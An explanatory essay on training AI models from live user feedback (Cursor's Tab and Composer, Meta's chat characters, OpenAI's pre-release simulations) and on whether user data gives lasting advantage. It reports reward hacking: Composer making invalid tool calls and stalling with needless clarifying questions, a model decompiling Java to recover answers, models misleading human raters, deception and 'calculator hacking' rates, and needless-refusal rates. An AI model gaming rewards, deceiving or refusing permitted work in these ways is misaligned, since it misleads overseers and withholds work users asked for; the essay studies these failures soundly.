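Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. The programmer either presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or keeps typing, so each suggestion gets quick feedback. In their September 2025 post on Tab, Jackson and colleagues explain that the model has to learn when to show nothing, as well as how to write better code. Often there is too little information to predict what the programmer will do next, and any suggestion is then a distraction.

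GitHub's Copilot used a separate filter for this in 2022. It scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot stayed silent if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead built the decision into Tab's reward. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns $a$, a rejected one costs $b$, and silence earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

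$$pa-(1-p)b=p(a+b)-b,$$

which is positive only when

$$p>\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

With $a=0.75$ and $b=0.25$, the threshold is 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. Only the ratio of $a$ to $b$ affects the threshold, so rewards of 3 and −1 would also put it at 25%, while setting $a$ equal to $b$ would raise it to 50%. Tab's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

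The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so Tab interrupted them less but gave them hardly any more code that they wanted. For example, if they used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and the number they reject would fall from 70 to about 49.

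RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this loop. That version uses an A/B test to decide whether to deploy the new model, but the test compares only acceptance rates, which a model can raise by suggesting only closing brackets.

### Why the data have to be fresh

Tab learns by a policy gradient method in the same family as REINFORCE. Averaged over many responses, the method's updates point in the direction that raises the average reward fastest, but only if the responses come from the model being trained. Once an update changes the weights, all the responses logged before then come from an older model.

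Suppose that in a given situation the old version showed suggestion S 80% of the time and suggestion T 20% of the time, while the new version does the reverse. The old logs then contain four times as many examples of S as they should, and a quarter as many of T. A developer can correct for this by counting each S as a quarter of an example and each T as four, but the result then depends heavily on a few programmers' reactions to T. The developer can avoid this problem by releasing the new version and recording how people respond to it.

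Training on old data can also push a useful change too far. If users of a wordy model prefer its shorter answers, training on their reactions makes the answers shorter. Further training on the same logs keeps shortening them, because the logs contain no complaints about answers that have become too short. Jackson and colleagues cite this kind of over-optimisation as a reason to keep Composer's data fully or almost fully on-policy.

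### Composer's five-hour cycle

While people use the current checkpoint of Composer, the editor records how they respond to its work, and Cursor gathers billions of tokens of these interactions. Cursor turns them into rewards and calculates how to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests the updated model for serious regressions. One of the tests, CursorBench, consists of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If the results are good, the checkpoint goes live in Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model. The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release up to four new versions in a day.

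Cursor has not published the reward formula. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes two measures that Cursor uses to compare versions of the software around its models, and the reward may well use something similar. The Keep Rate is the fraction of the agent's code that is still in the user's files after fixed intervals. For the second measure, a language model judges from the user's replies whether they are satisfied. Moving on to the next feature counts as satisfaction, and pasting an error report counts as dissatisfaction.

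Composer 2 has about a trillion weights, which take up roughly a terabyte. To update the model every few hours, Cursor sends its servers only the differences between versions. RL makes small changes to the weights, so the differences compress to a few gigabytes, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

Each update also needs very many interactions, because a single reaction is weak evidence about the model. Suppose users keep 80% of edits written in one style and 80.5% of those in another. With 1,000 edits in each style, chance alone typically shifts the difference by about 1.8 percentage points, much more than the real difference of half a point. With 100,000 of each, chance typically shifts it by only about 0.18 points.

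Another reason real use is noisier than simulated practice is that the model gets only one attempt at each user's request. This problem comes up in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview with Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that helps run the model. In simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and training compares the attempts with one another, which cancels out the task's difficulty. When a single attempt at a real request fails, the model may have done badly or the task may have been close to impossible.

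Real-time RL needs large batches of fresh data, and Cassano says that processors sit idle for long periods while Cursor waits for users to produce the next batch. In simulation, Cursor keeps them busy by running training and practice at the same time, though this makes the data slightly outdated. Failed experiments also do less harm in simulation because they waste only computing time, while a strange answer in the live product spoils a user's work.

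For these reasons, Composer gets most of its skill from other kinds of training. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and went through further pretraining on code and a long period of RL in simulated Cursor sessions. Cassano points out that real-time RL can't build a model from scratch, because people won't use a bad model and so won't give it feedback.

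### The results for Composer 1.5

Cursor has published one set of A/B results for the live loop, covering the earlier Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but the post omits the number of users, the length of the test and the confidence intervals, so readers can't judge how much of the difference was chance. It also doesn't give the starting rates or specify whether the percentages are relative. If 10% of users used to send a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring that to 9.7%, or about one fewer dissatisfied follow-up per 320 users, whereas a fall of 3.13 percentage points would bring it to 6.9%. By contrast, *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) reports both its sample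 size, more than 15,000 users of the open-source coding agent OpenHands, and how far its method narrowed the confidence intervals.

The shorter wait makes the other two results harder to interpret, because people may complain less about an agent that answers faster, even if its code is no better.

Whether an edit stays in place is also an imperfect sign of its quality. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines of code that people and AI agents had added to 215 open-source projects. The size of a file and how recently it had changed were better predictors of whether someone would modify an agent's lines than the code itself was. Some edits last only because nobody has had a reason to open the file. This doesn't bias an A/B test, which spreads frequently and rarely edited files evenly between the two groups, but it adds noise when Cursor rewards a single edit.

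### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer calls tools to read files and run commands, and sometimes a call is invalid, for example because it has the wrong format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from training. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward.

Suppose Composer succeeds at a type of task 20% of the time, earning 1 for each success and −1 for each failure. A genuine attempt then earns −0.6 on average, so training makes genuine attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all responses add up to one, something else must become more likely, and broken calls were the only failure that training didn't discourage. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples.

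The other reward hack was harder to spot because it looked like good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Under Tab's rewards of 0.75 for an accepted edit and −0.25 for a rejected one, an edit with a 15% chance of being accepted would score −0.10 on average, while asking a question or staying silent would score 0. Tab was meant to stay silent in such cases because the programmer hadn't asked for anything, but Composer's users have asked for work, and unnecessary questions delay it.

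Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward function, asking never became the worse choice, however many questions Composer had already asked. Without a fix, the rate of edits would have fallen steeply. The team noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the edit rate.

### Whether users expose cheating

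Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because it can exploit faults anywhere between the editor and the reward. But they argue that hacking is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

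If the model disables a failing test instead of fixing the bug, a programmer who runs the program will soon find out. Real use also removes a problem Cassano describes, in which a model detects that it is in a simulated environment and uses tricks it doesn't use in production.

Cursor's examples fit the argument poorly, though. People whose tasks ended in a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but the pipeline was discarding exactly those examples. Engineers found the problem with clarifying questions by watching the rate of edits, and the post doesn't mention complaints. Problems are also easier to catch in simulations than the argument suggests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes giving the model codebases with a feature removed and asking it to rebuild the feature. The model sometimes recovered the answer from leftover files instead, in one case by decompiling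 Java code. Cursor caught this with automated monitoring, with no users involved.

The argument also depends on users noticing the failure soon enough. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After training on human preferences, the model was no better at the programming tasks, but the rate at which people approved incorrect programs rose by 18.3%. Rewards based on such approval would have favoured the change.

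Other faults emerge only after months. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted the Cursor editor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated code checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%. Both increases lasted and slowed later work. These projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, when its agent ran on other companies' models, so the study didn't test Composer. But it suggests that programmers keep code with problems they haven't yet seen.

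With a five-hour cycle, Cursor can't train on such problems in time. If a bug is discovered after a week, Cursor may already have released more than 30 newer versions, and the complaint is about a model that has been replaced. Cursor could wait longer before scoring each edit, but then the data would no longer be on-policy.

### Feedback on tasks that take hours

Most interactions with Composer are short enough that Cursor gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users checking in every few hours or less often. Users will then give less feedback, but it should be clearer because they will be judging a finished result instead of a single edit.

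Cassano says that Cursor has been shortening the update cycle to make training more stable while the team finds the right settings, but will later need to lengthen it again as tasks grow.

Longer tasks also make it harder to tell which steps caused the outcome. Suppose an agent makes 300 tool calls over three hours and the user rejects the result because of a wrong assumption in the 40th. A single negative reward discourages all 300 calls, including the sensible ones. When Composer 2 trains on long tasks in simulation, it periodically summarises its work to free up context space, and Cursor applies the final reward to every token in the chain, including the summaries. Errors in assigning credit average out over enough tasks, but long tasks provide fewer examples.

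For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a more targeted method. Suppose the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, then recovers and finishes the job. The final reward hardly reflects the mistake, so Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. It then trains on that turn much as SDPO does, with the hint in place of the user's next message. The method only works if a person or program has already found the faulty step. A user who returns after three hours and dislikes the result may not know where it went wrong. *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, still lists this problem as future work.

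### Cursor's data after the sale to SpaceX

*Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, on 14 August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build at the end of November. In early December, Cursor's product page, *Composer*, still described real-time RL with several new checkpoints a day and listed Composer 2.5 as the latest version.

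User interactions now also help train a larger model with a slower release cycle. Cursor's *Grok 4.5* announces a model that Cursor trained with SpaceXAI and released in July. Its training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor recording programmers' work with agents. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes training the successor on model-generated data and with RL on prepared tasks, and doesn't mention a live loop. Grok 4.5 generated the SFT examples for Grok 4.6, so Grok 4.6 may have indirectly learned some of what Grok 4.5 had learned from Cursor's users.

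## Testing a new version before and after release

A training run can raise the reward and still produce a worse model, so developers put each candidate through a series of checks. They start with cheap tests that involve no users and finish in the live product. Cursor fits its regression tests into a five-hour cycle, while Meta had weeks for each version of its chat characters. A typical order is:

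| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out conversations | Worse replies to ordinary requests; changes in length, tone or refusals | Faults that the automatic grader overlooks |
| Fixed benchmarks | Lost skills, such as coding | Anything outside the fixed questions |
| Human comparison | Replies that score well but that people dislike | Small differences, rare faults, errors that annotators can't recognise |
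| Small A/B test | Changes in what real users do | Rare harms, slow harms, effects that leave no trace in the log |
| Staged release | Serious faults that are fairly common | Faults that affect people who don't yet have the new version |
| Monitoring | Rare faults and unexpected uses | Harms that nobody reports and no classifier recognises |

If a serious fault appears after release, the developer can roll back, which means returning users to the previous version.

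### Before any user sees the model

The developer holds some logged conversations out of training for testing, because a model can improve on examples it has trained on without improving on new ones. At Meta, the candidate and the current version reply to the same held-out prompts, and reward models pick the better reply. The candidate's win rate is the share of prompts on which they pick its reply. Simple programs also count emojis and overlong blocks of text, and a language model checks for lecturing and needless refusals. On internal conversations, Nie and colleagues found that needless refusals peaked at more than 30% of replies around versions 5 and 6, then fell to about 20% by version 15.

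Because benchmarks use the same questions for every version, Meta could tell that version 7 scored 19 points below Llama 3.1 70B on the MBPP coding test.

For human comparisons, annotators chat with two models at once and choose between their replies at each turn. A program then continues the conversation with one of the two replies at random, regardless of which one the annotator preferred. Otherwise the history would fill up with the favoured model's replies, which might give it an advantage in later turns. Before the public launch, annotators preferred each new version to its predecessor only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward models gave win rates of 53.6% to 57.6%. The annotators' margins are small enough to be hard to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 comparisons, a true win rate of 52.5% could easily be measured as anything from 49% to 56%.

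Meta also requires each version to pass automated safety tests and a review by a red team, people who try to make the model behave badly.

### Turning old conversations into tests

Developers can test a new version on conversations chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes Production Benchmarks built around real conversations that earlier models had handled poorly. On the mental health benchmark, the share of acceptable replies rose from 68.4% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 91.5% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

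Testing models on requests that the older model failed favours the newer model. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of requests, but on different requests. The newer model would get a perfect score on a test made only of the older model's failures, although neither is better overall. OpenAI cautions that error rates on these benchmarks don't represent average use.

OpenAI also measured deception, meaning replies that misrepresent the model's reasoning or what it did. For the first row of this table, automated monitors read the models' reasoning in conversations from an A/B test before the full release:

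| Test of deception | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had led to deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Question about a missing image, with a strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Coding tasks designed to be impossible | 17.6% | 25.6% |

Deception became rarer in real use but more common in two of the artificial tests. Both findings can be right. When a prompt demands a single integer and the image is missing, GPT-5.2 tends to invent one, but few users would send such a prompt. Real traffic gives an idea of how often a weakness exposed by an artificial test matters.

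In 2026 OpenAI replayed ordinary conversations as well as difficult ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off recent ChatGPT conversations after a randomly chosen user message and had a candidate model write the next reply. A grading model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of bad replies as a forecast, which they could compare with the rate after release. They used about 1.3 million conversations from people who allowed training on their data, and left out business accounts and temporary chats.

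OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. OpenAI's older tests, built from difficult prompts, were right in 7 of the 13. The simulation's median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

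For GPT-5.4, the simulation did about as well overall as a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each type of misbehaviour would be as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 types, but its average score was no better. It beat the simple forecast for eight of the 11 types that changed substantially. Those are the types a developer most wants to know about, but nobody knows before release which ones they will be.

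The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. The method can still help find new faults, since an automated audit of simulated replies would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it.

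Replays are harder for agents because an unreleased model running commands on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge comparing simulated work with real work mistook the simulation for real work only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, after the imitating model received the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

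Models may act differently when a conversation looks like a test or part of training, and replayed conversations contain fewer such clues than conventional tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly all conventional tests as tests.

A replay stops after one reply, so it can't show how users would adapt to the new model. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The company still tests models on difficult prompts, and reports that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from real use and from red teams.

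### Meta's A/B tests

Only live users can show how people respond to a new version. Meta typically gives the new version to a random 10% of traffic for seven days and compares it with another 10% that keeps the current version. Because both groups use the product in the same week, a holiday or a news event affects them equally.

Let $Y_{i,d}$ be 1 if person $i$ used the characters on day $d$ and 0 if not. For a group of $n$ people and a set of days $D$, engagement breadth is

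$$\text{breadth}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}Y_{i,d}.$$

Let $S_i$ be person $i$'s total use over the week, such as the number of messages sent, and let $A_i$ be 1 if that total is above zero. Engagement depth is

$$\text{depth}=\frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}.$$

For either measure, the percentage lift compares the test group's average with the control group's:

$$\text{lift}=100\left(\frac{\text{test}}{\text{control}}-1\right).$$

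If breadth is 20% in the control group and 21% in the test group, the lift is 5%.

Depth can be misleading on its own because it leaves out people who never used the characters. Suppose 100 people in the control group send 20 messages each, so depth is 20. In the test group, 100 people do the same, but the new version also attracts 50 others who send two messages each. Depth falls to 14, a lift of −30%, although nobody has lost interest and the group has sent more messages in total. Likewise, a version that drives away casual users can raise depth.

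For each lift, Nie and colleagues calculate a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data. If the range includes zero, the difference could be due to chance. Fixing the length of the test in advance also reduces false alarms. A team that checked the results every day for a week and stopped at the first significant difference would get a false alarm about one time in six instead of one in 20.

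### Version 12

On conversations from user traffic, the reward model rated replies from version 12 of Meta's characters higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time. Successful versions had typically scored between 50% and 65%. But on internal conversations, version 12's win rate was only 43.7%. In the A/B test, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed, so an influx of casual users probably doesn't explain the drop in depth.

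Nie and colleagues diagnose over-optimisation. A reward model learns from a limited range of replies and must extrapolate to others. Suppose annotators have compared replies with zero, one or two emojis and usually preferred those with more. The reward model may learn that every emoji adds half a point. That works reasonably well up to two, but RL can find replies with six emojis, which the reward model scores three points higher than replies with none and users find childish. The reward model hasn't learned to penalise such replies because its training data contain none. The more strongly RL optimises the score, the more of it comes from errors like this.

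Emoji use jumped in versions 11 and 12, and Meta later changed its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce it. But emojis can't be the whole explanation, since version 11 had one of the largest engagement gains.

The reward model may not have been the main source of the emojis. In a separate experiment, Meta removed all emojis from the reward model's input, and the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of RL. This is probably because models copy the style of earlier turns, and the conversations used as prompts already contained emojis. In a flywheel, those turns come from previous versions, so a habit can pass from one version to the next even if it isn't rewarded.

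Meta now tries to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, ideally at 60%, and treats a large gap between user and internal conversations as a warning. Training is meant to raise the win rate, but successive versions are only weeks apart and annotators had found small differences between them, so a win rate of 70% is more likely to reflect errors in the reward model than a large improvement in quality. Engagement recovered in versions 13 to 15, which stayed within the limit. However, the exact limit is based largely on one failure, and a model could exploit the reward model without reaching 65%.

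### How many users it takes to detect a rare harm

An A/B test large enough to measure engagement can still be far too small to measure harm. Suppose the current version causes some harm to 1.0 in 1,000 users during the test and the new one would cause it to 1.5. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the increase (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, the number of users needed in each arm is approximately

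$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

The two numbers in the first bracket come from the 5% and 80% requirements. With $p_1=0.001$ and $p_2=0.0015$, the formula gives about 78,000 users per arm, and the developer would expect 78 cases in one arm and 117 in the other. With 5,000 users per arm, it would expect five cases in one arm and seven or eight in the other, and would have about a one-in-ten chance of detecting the increase.

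If each arm gets 10% of traffic, a test with 78,000 users per arm requires a product with 780,000 users that week. For a harm 100 times rarer, each arm needs about 7.8 million users. These figures also assume that the developer detects every case. If its classifier catches only half, the measured rates are halved and the first test needs twice as many users, about 157,000 per arm.

A test that finds no statistically significant difference between versions may just have been too small to detect one. Testing for many harms at once can cause false alarms, since 20 tests at the 5% level will produce one on average even if the new version is no worse. Even a large test can't detect a harm that takes months to develop, such as growing dependence on a companion character, unless it runs long enough.

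### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the developer gives the new version to successively larger groups and pauses to look for problems. If none of the first $n$ users has a particular problem, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as $3/n$, or one in 1,000 for a stage with 3,000 users.

The first groups to receive a new version may also differ from later ones. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users due to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Use by these groups may not reveal how the model behaves with a teenager on a free account.

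If a developer moves everyone to the new version and compares the weeks before and after release, it can mistake a change in how people use the product for a change in the model. In Williams and colleagues' data, the rate of the typical type of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) may explain some of this. Keeping a small random group of users on the old version for a few more weeks gives a fairer comparison.

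A developer can roll back a release only if it has kept the old weights, along with the matching instructions and software, ready to run. It can then redirect requests to the old version without training anything, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after missing warnings about an update to GPT-4o. Rolling back also restores the old version's faults, including any that the new version had fixed.

A rollback leaves the faulty version's conversations in the log. The developer needs to record which version wrote each reply so it can exclude those conversations from the next round of training or use them as examples of what to avoid.

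## How much user data improves models

The engagement gains at Meta and the fall in complaints at Cursor come from comparisons of whole versions of a model, so they can't show how much users' conversations contributed. To find out, a developer would have to train two models from the same starting point on the same budget, one with interaction logs and the other with the best alternative data. Companies have published very few such comparisons, and some of their best-known claims include no figures.

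### What the alternatives already supply

Training data can also come from experts who write example answers, programs that check solutions to simulated tasks, and strong models that generate examples for weaker ones, but user logs contain things these sources tend to miss. An expert inventing a request usually states it more clearly than a hurried user would, and a simulation includes only the goals its designers thought of. A strong model can't explain how one company's billing software works if it was never given that information.

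Logs are a much better source of requests than of good answers. In experiments by Liu and colleagues with the LMSYS conversations, the Mistral model started with a WildBench score of −19.0. Training it on users' praise and complaints raised the score only to −18.8, while training it on GPT-4o-mini's answers to randomly chosen requests from the same logs raised it to 49.0.

Corrections also seem to add less as models improve. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in responses, a weaker model repaired 42.7% of them without feedback and 77.9% with simulated feedback. A stronger model already repaired 86.3% without feedback, so the feedback raised its share only to 95.6%.

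If a program can check the result, that check is usually a better guide than the user's reaction. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained small agents each simulated night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted. In customer-service tasks, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked. Of the attempts accepted based on their reactions, 80% were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for. Shopping tasks went better because those users knew what they had received. Four of five agents trained on clear reactions stayed close to agents trained on the true outcomes for two weeks, but they had lost that advantage by day 60. Real customers may be less polite than simulated ones, so the 80% figure shouldn't be applied to them.

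### GitHub's claim about Microsoft employees

When GitHub changed Copilot's default to allow training on individual users' data, one reason it gave was its experience of training on Microsoft employees' interactions, which it had begun the previous year. It reports "meaningful improvements, including increased acceptance rates in multiple languages". GitHub's post includes no numbers, and GitHub doesn't name the languages, describe the comparison or say whether acceptance fell in any other language. The claim is plausible, but GitHub made it while asking users for data.

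GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more accepted and retained characters. These figures don't show how much user data contributed, because they describe a whole new model that also responded with 35% less delay.

To train its next-edit model, which predicts where a programmer will make a change and what it will be, GitHub recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers. It found that a smaller, carefully selected set of sessions produced better models than a larger, less selective one. The first model trained on the volunteers' sessions was also the first to beat the unmodified models GitHub had tried. A company can collect this kind of data without millions of customers if it has employees who are willing to be recorded.

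### Tencent's code completion

Tencent has published much more detail about its coding assistant, CodeBuddy. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a completion model on the code programmers end up writing. For each completion request, the system records the code before and after the cursor. It waits until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, then treats whatever code is now between them as the correct completion. A language model trims this code to a length that a person could check in seconds, and further checks remove faulty code and passwords. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the completion model to produce the trimmed code.

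The results compare this model with one trained only on static data:

| Users and measure | Static data | Echo |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent staff, suggestions accepted | 25.7% | 35.7% |
| Tencent staff, share of code written by the model | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| External users, suggestions accepted | 25.0% | 37.6% |
| External users, share of code written by the model | 36.1% | 40.6% |

These gains were measured in real use, but they are hard to attribute to user data alone. The staff figures come from five months in which the team kept changing how it extracted, trimmed, checked and mixed the examples. Dong and colleagues don't report a control group that kept the old model over the same months. Among staff, acceptance rose by 39% in relative terms while the model's share of the code rose by only 9%, so the new model may have been making fewer or shorter suggestions.

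The training set was surprisingly small. About 10,000 daily users sent an average of 273 requests each, or 2.7 million a day. The main training set had 50,000 examples, equal to less than 2% of one day's requests. A rival with 1,000 equally active users could collect that many in under three weeks, even if only one request in 100 yielded a usable example.

Dong and colleagues also trained on 30,000 to 200,000 Python examples and found that scores generally kept rising. They conclude that the supply of improvement is "inexhaustible". But the scores measured how closely the output's wording matched reference code, and the experiment stopped at 200,000 examples, so it can't show whether scores would level off at 20 million.

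### The Chatbot Arena experiment

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) provides a much cleaner comparison. It examines Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The paper argues that large companies gain an unfair advantage there, partly because they receive more of the visitors' prompts. To estimate how much those prompts help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with 7 billion weights from the company Cohere. All three were trained for the same number of steps and differed only in the share of Arena data in the mix. The rest was Cohere's own collection of instruction, maths, coding and multilingual examples.

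| Arena data in the mix | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. Arena, which runs the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, replied that this gain was on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts graded by a language model, and that the experiment provides no evidence of a similar gain on Chatbot Arena, where people vote.

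Arena is right about what the experiment measured. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard scores correlate 98.6% with the human rankings, but that figure describes models in general. A model trained on Arena data could learn habits that raise its scores from the grading model more than its ratings from people. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the visitors' prompts from the effect of the answers paired with them, which may have been better than Cohere's.

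Even so, a gain of 26 points on a fixed budget is large. It is good evidence that training on a population's requests helps a model answer requests from that population, although general knowledge did not improve.

### Why a gain may not carry over

Part of the benefit of training on user data comes from repeated prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of Arena prompts from December 2024 reappeared verbatim in January 2025. A company with December's prompts could therefore train its model on some of the prompts used to test it in January.

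The rest depends on what people ask for. If tasks of type $c$ make up a share $w_c$ of use and training changes performance on them by $g_c$, the average change is

$$G=\sum_c w_c\,g_c.$$

Suppose training on a developer's logs improves coding by 10 points and worsens creative writing by 4. If 80% of its users' requests are for code and the rest are for creative writing, the average gain is 7.2 points. For a second group with only 20% code requests, the same model is 1.2 points worse on average.

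This can happen even between similar tasks, such as completing code and suggesting edits, which both consist of guessing what a programmer will type next. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports an online experiment in which GitHub replaced Copilot's separate completion model with a model it had trained to suggest edits. Users accepted 22.45% fewer suggestions (±11.24), and GitHub had to add RL aimed at completion. Tencent's result with external users is encouraging by comparison, but in that case only the users changed, not the task.

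### When more users produce a lasting lead

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) shows when this kind of learning protects a market leader. In its model, an incumbent $I$ and an entrant $E$ compete on price in every period, and the winner serves all customers. Firm $i$'s product has a value $s_i$ without user data, plus $f_i(N_i)$ from learning, where $N_i$ is the number of periods the firm has already won. Learning eventually reaches a maximum. Future periods count for less than the present one, by a factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1.

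What matters is each firm's average value from learning, now and later, if it were to win from now on:

$$L_i=(1-\delta)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\delta^{\,j} f_i(N_i+j).$$

The entrant wins if $s_E+L_E\ge s_I+L_I$. Suppose $\delta=0.9$ and the incumbent has already learned all it can, which is worth 10 points to its customers. The entrant has no data at all:

| How the entrant would learn | $L_E$ | Lead it needs in $s$ |
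|---|---|---|
| 8 points after one period, 10 after two | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 point per period, up to 10 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| 2 points per period, up to 20 | 11.7 | None |

In the first row, returns from more data diminish quickly, so the incumbent's data provide little protection. In the second, the same total takes ten periods to learn, and the entrant must start with a considerably better product. In the third, the entrant learns from data more effectively and wins despite starting with no customers, because it can expect enough future profit to attract its first customers with very low prices.

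This result depends on the low prices. If both products had to be free, customers would compare only what they get today, and the entrant would need a 10-point lead in all three rows. Free chatbots are close to that case, although an entrant can still offer more generous usage limits. The model also assumes that firms know each other's learning curves and that old data never lose their value.

There is little direct evidence about which row best describes language models. Facebook's self-feeding chatbot gained much less from deployment data when it already had plenty of ordinary examples, which seems to fit the first row. But average accuracy can understate the value of rare cases. In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright give the example of car collision warnings, where going from 99% to 99.99% accuracy takes an enormous amount of driving and is worth far more than the small increase suggests.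 The same may be true of an agent that handles payments unsupervised.

They also distinguish learning that helps every customer from learning that helps only the person who supplied the data. A chatbot's memory of one user's projects makes that user reluctant to leave but doesn't help attract new users.

In the model, forcing a leader to share its data often helps consumers. But an entrant that expects to receive the data has less reason to offer low prices early on, and consumers sometimes end up worse off.

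### Private, current and hard to simulate

The best argument for a lasting advantage is that some of the data in user logs is not available anywhere else. Dong and colleagues describe most human problem-solving as unpublished and confined to private workflows, internal projects and decisions made in the moment. Jin and colleagues had to simulate users for their maths experiment because they could find no open dataset showing real people working through hard reasoning problems with a model.

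Logs are also current, and this affects the leader's position in two ways. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a firm's useful data as a stock that grows with use and loses value as people's requests change. In a simple monthly version,

$$D_{t+1}=(1-\mu)D_t+\eta Q_t,$$

where $Q_t$ is usage, $\eta$ is the useful data obtained per unit of usage and $\mu$ is the share that goes out of date. If a leader collects 10 million useful examples a month and 20% of its stock expires, the stock levels off at 50 million. An entrant that attracts equal usage has almost half as much after three months and 93% after a year, so past data give little protection. An entrant with a tenth of the usage never gets beyond 5 million. The advantage belongs to whoever has the users now.

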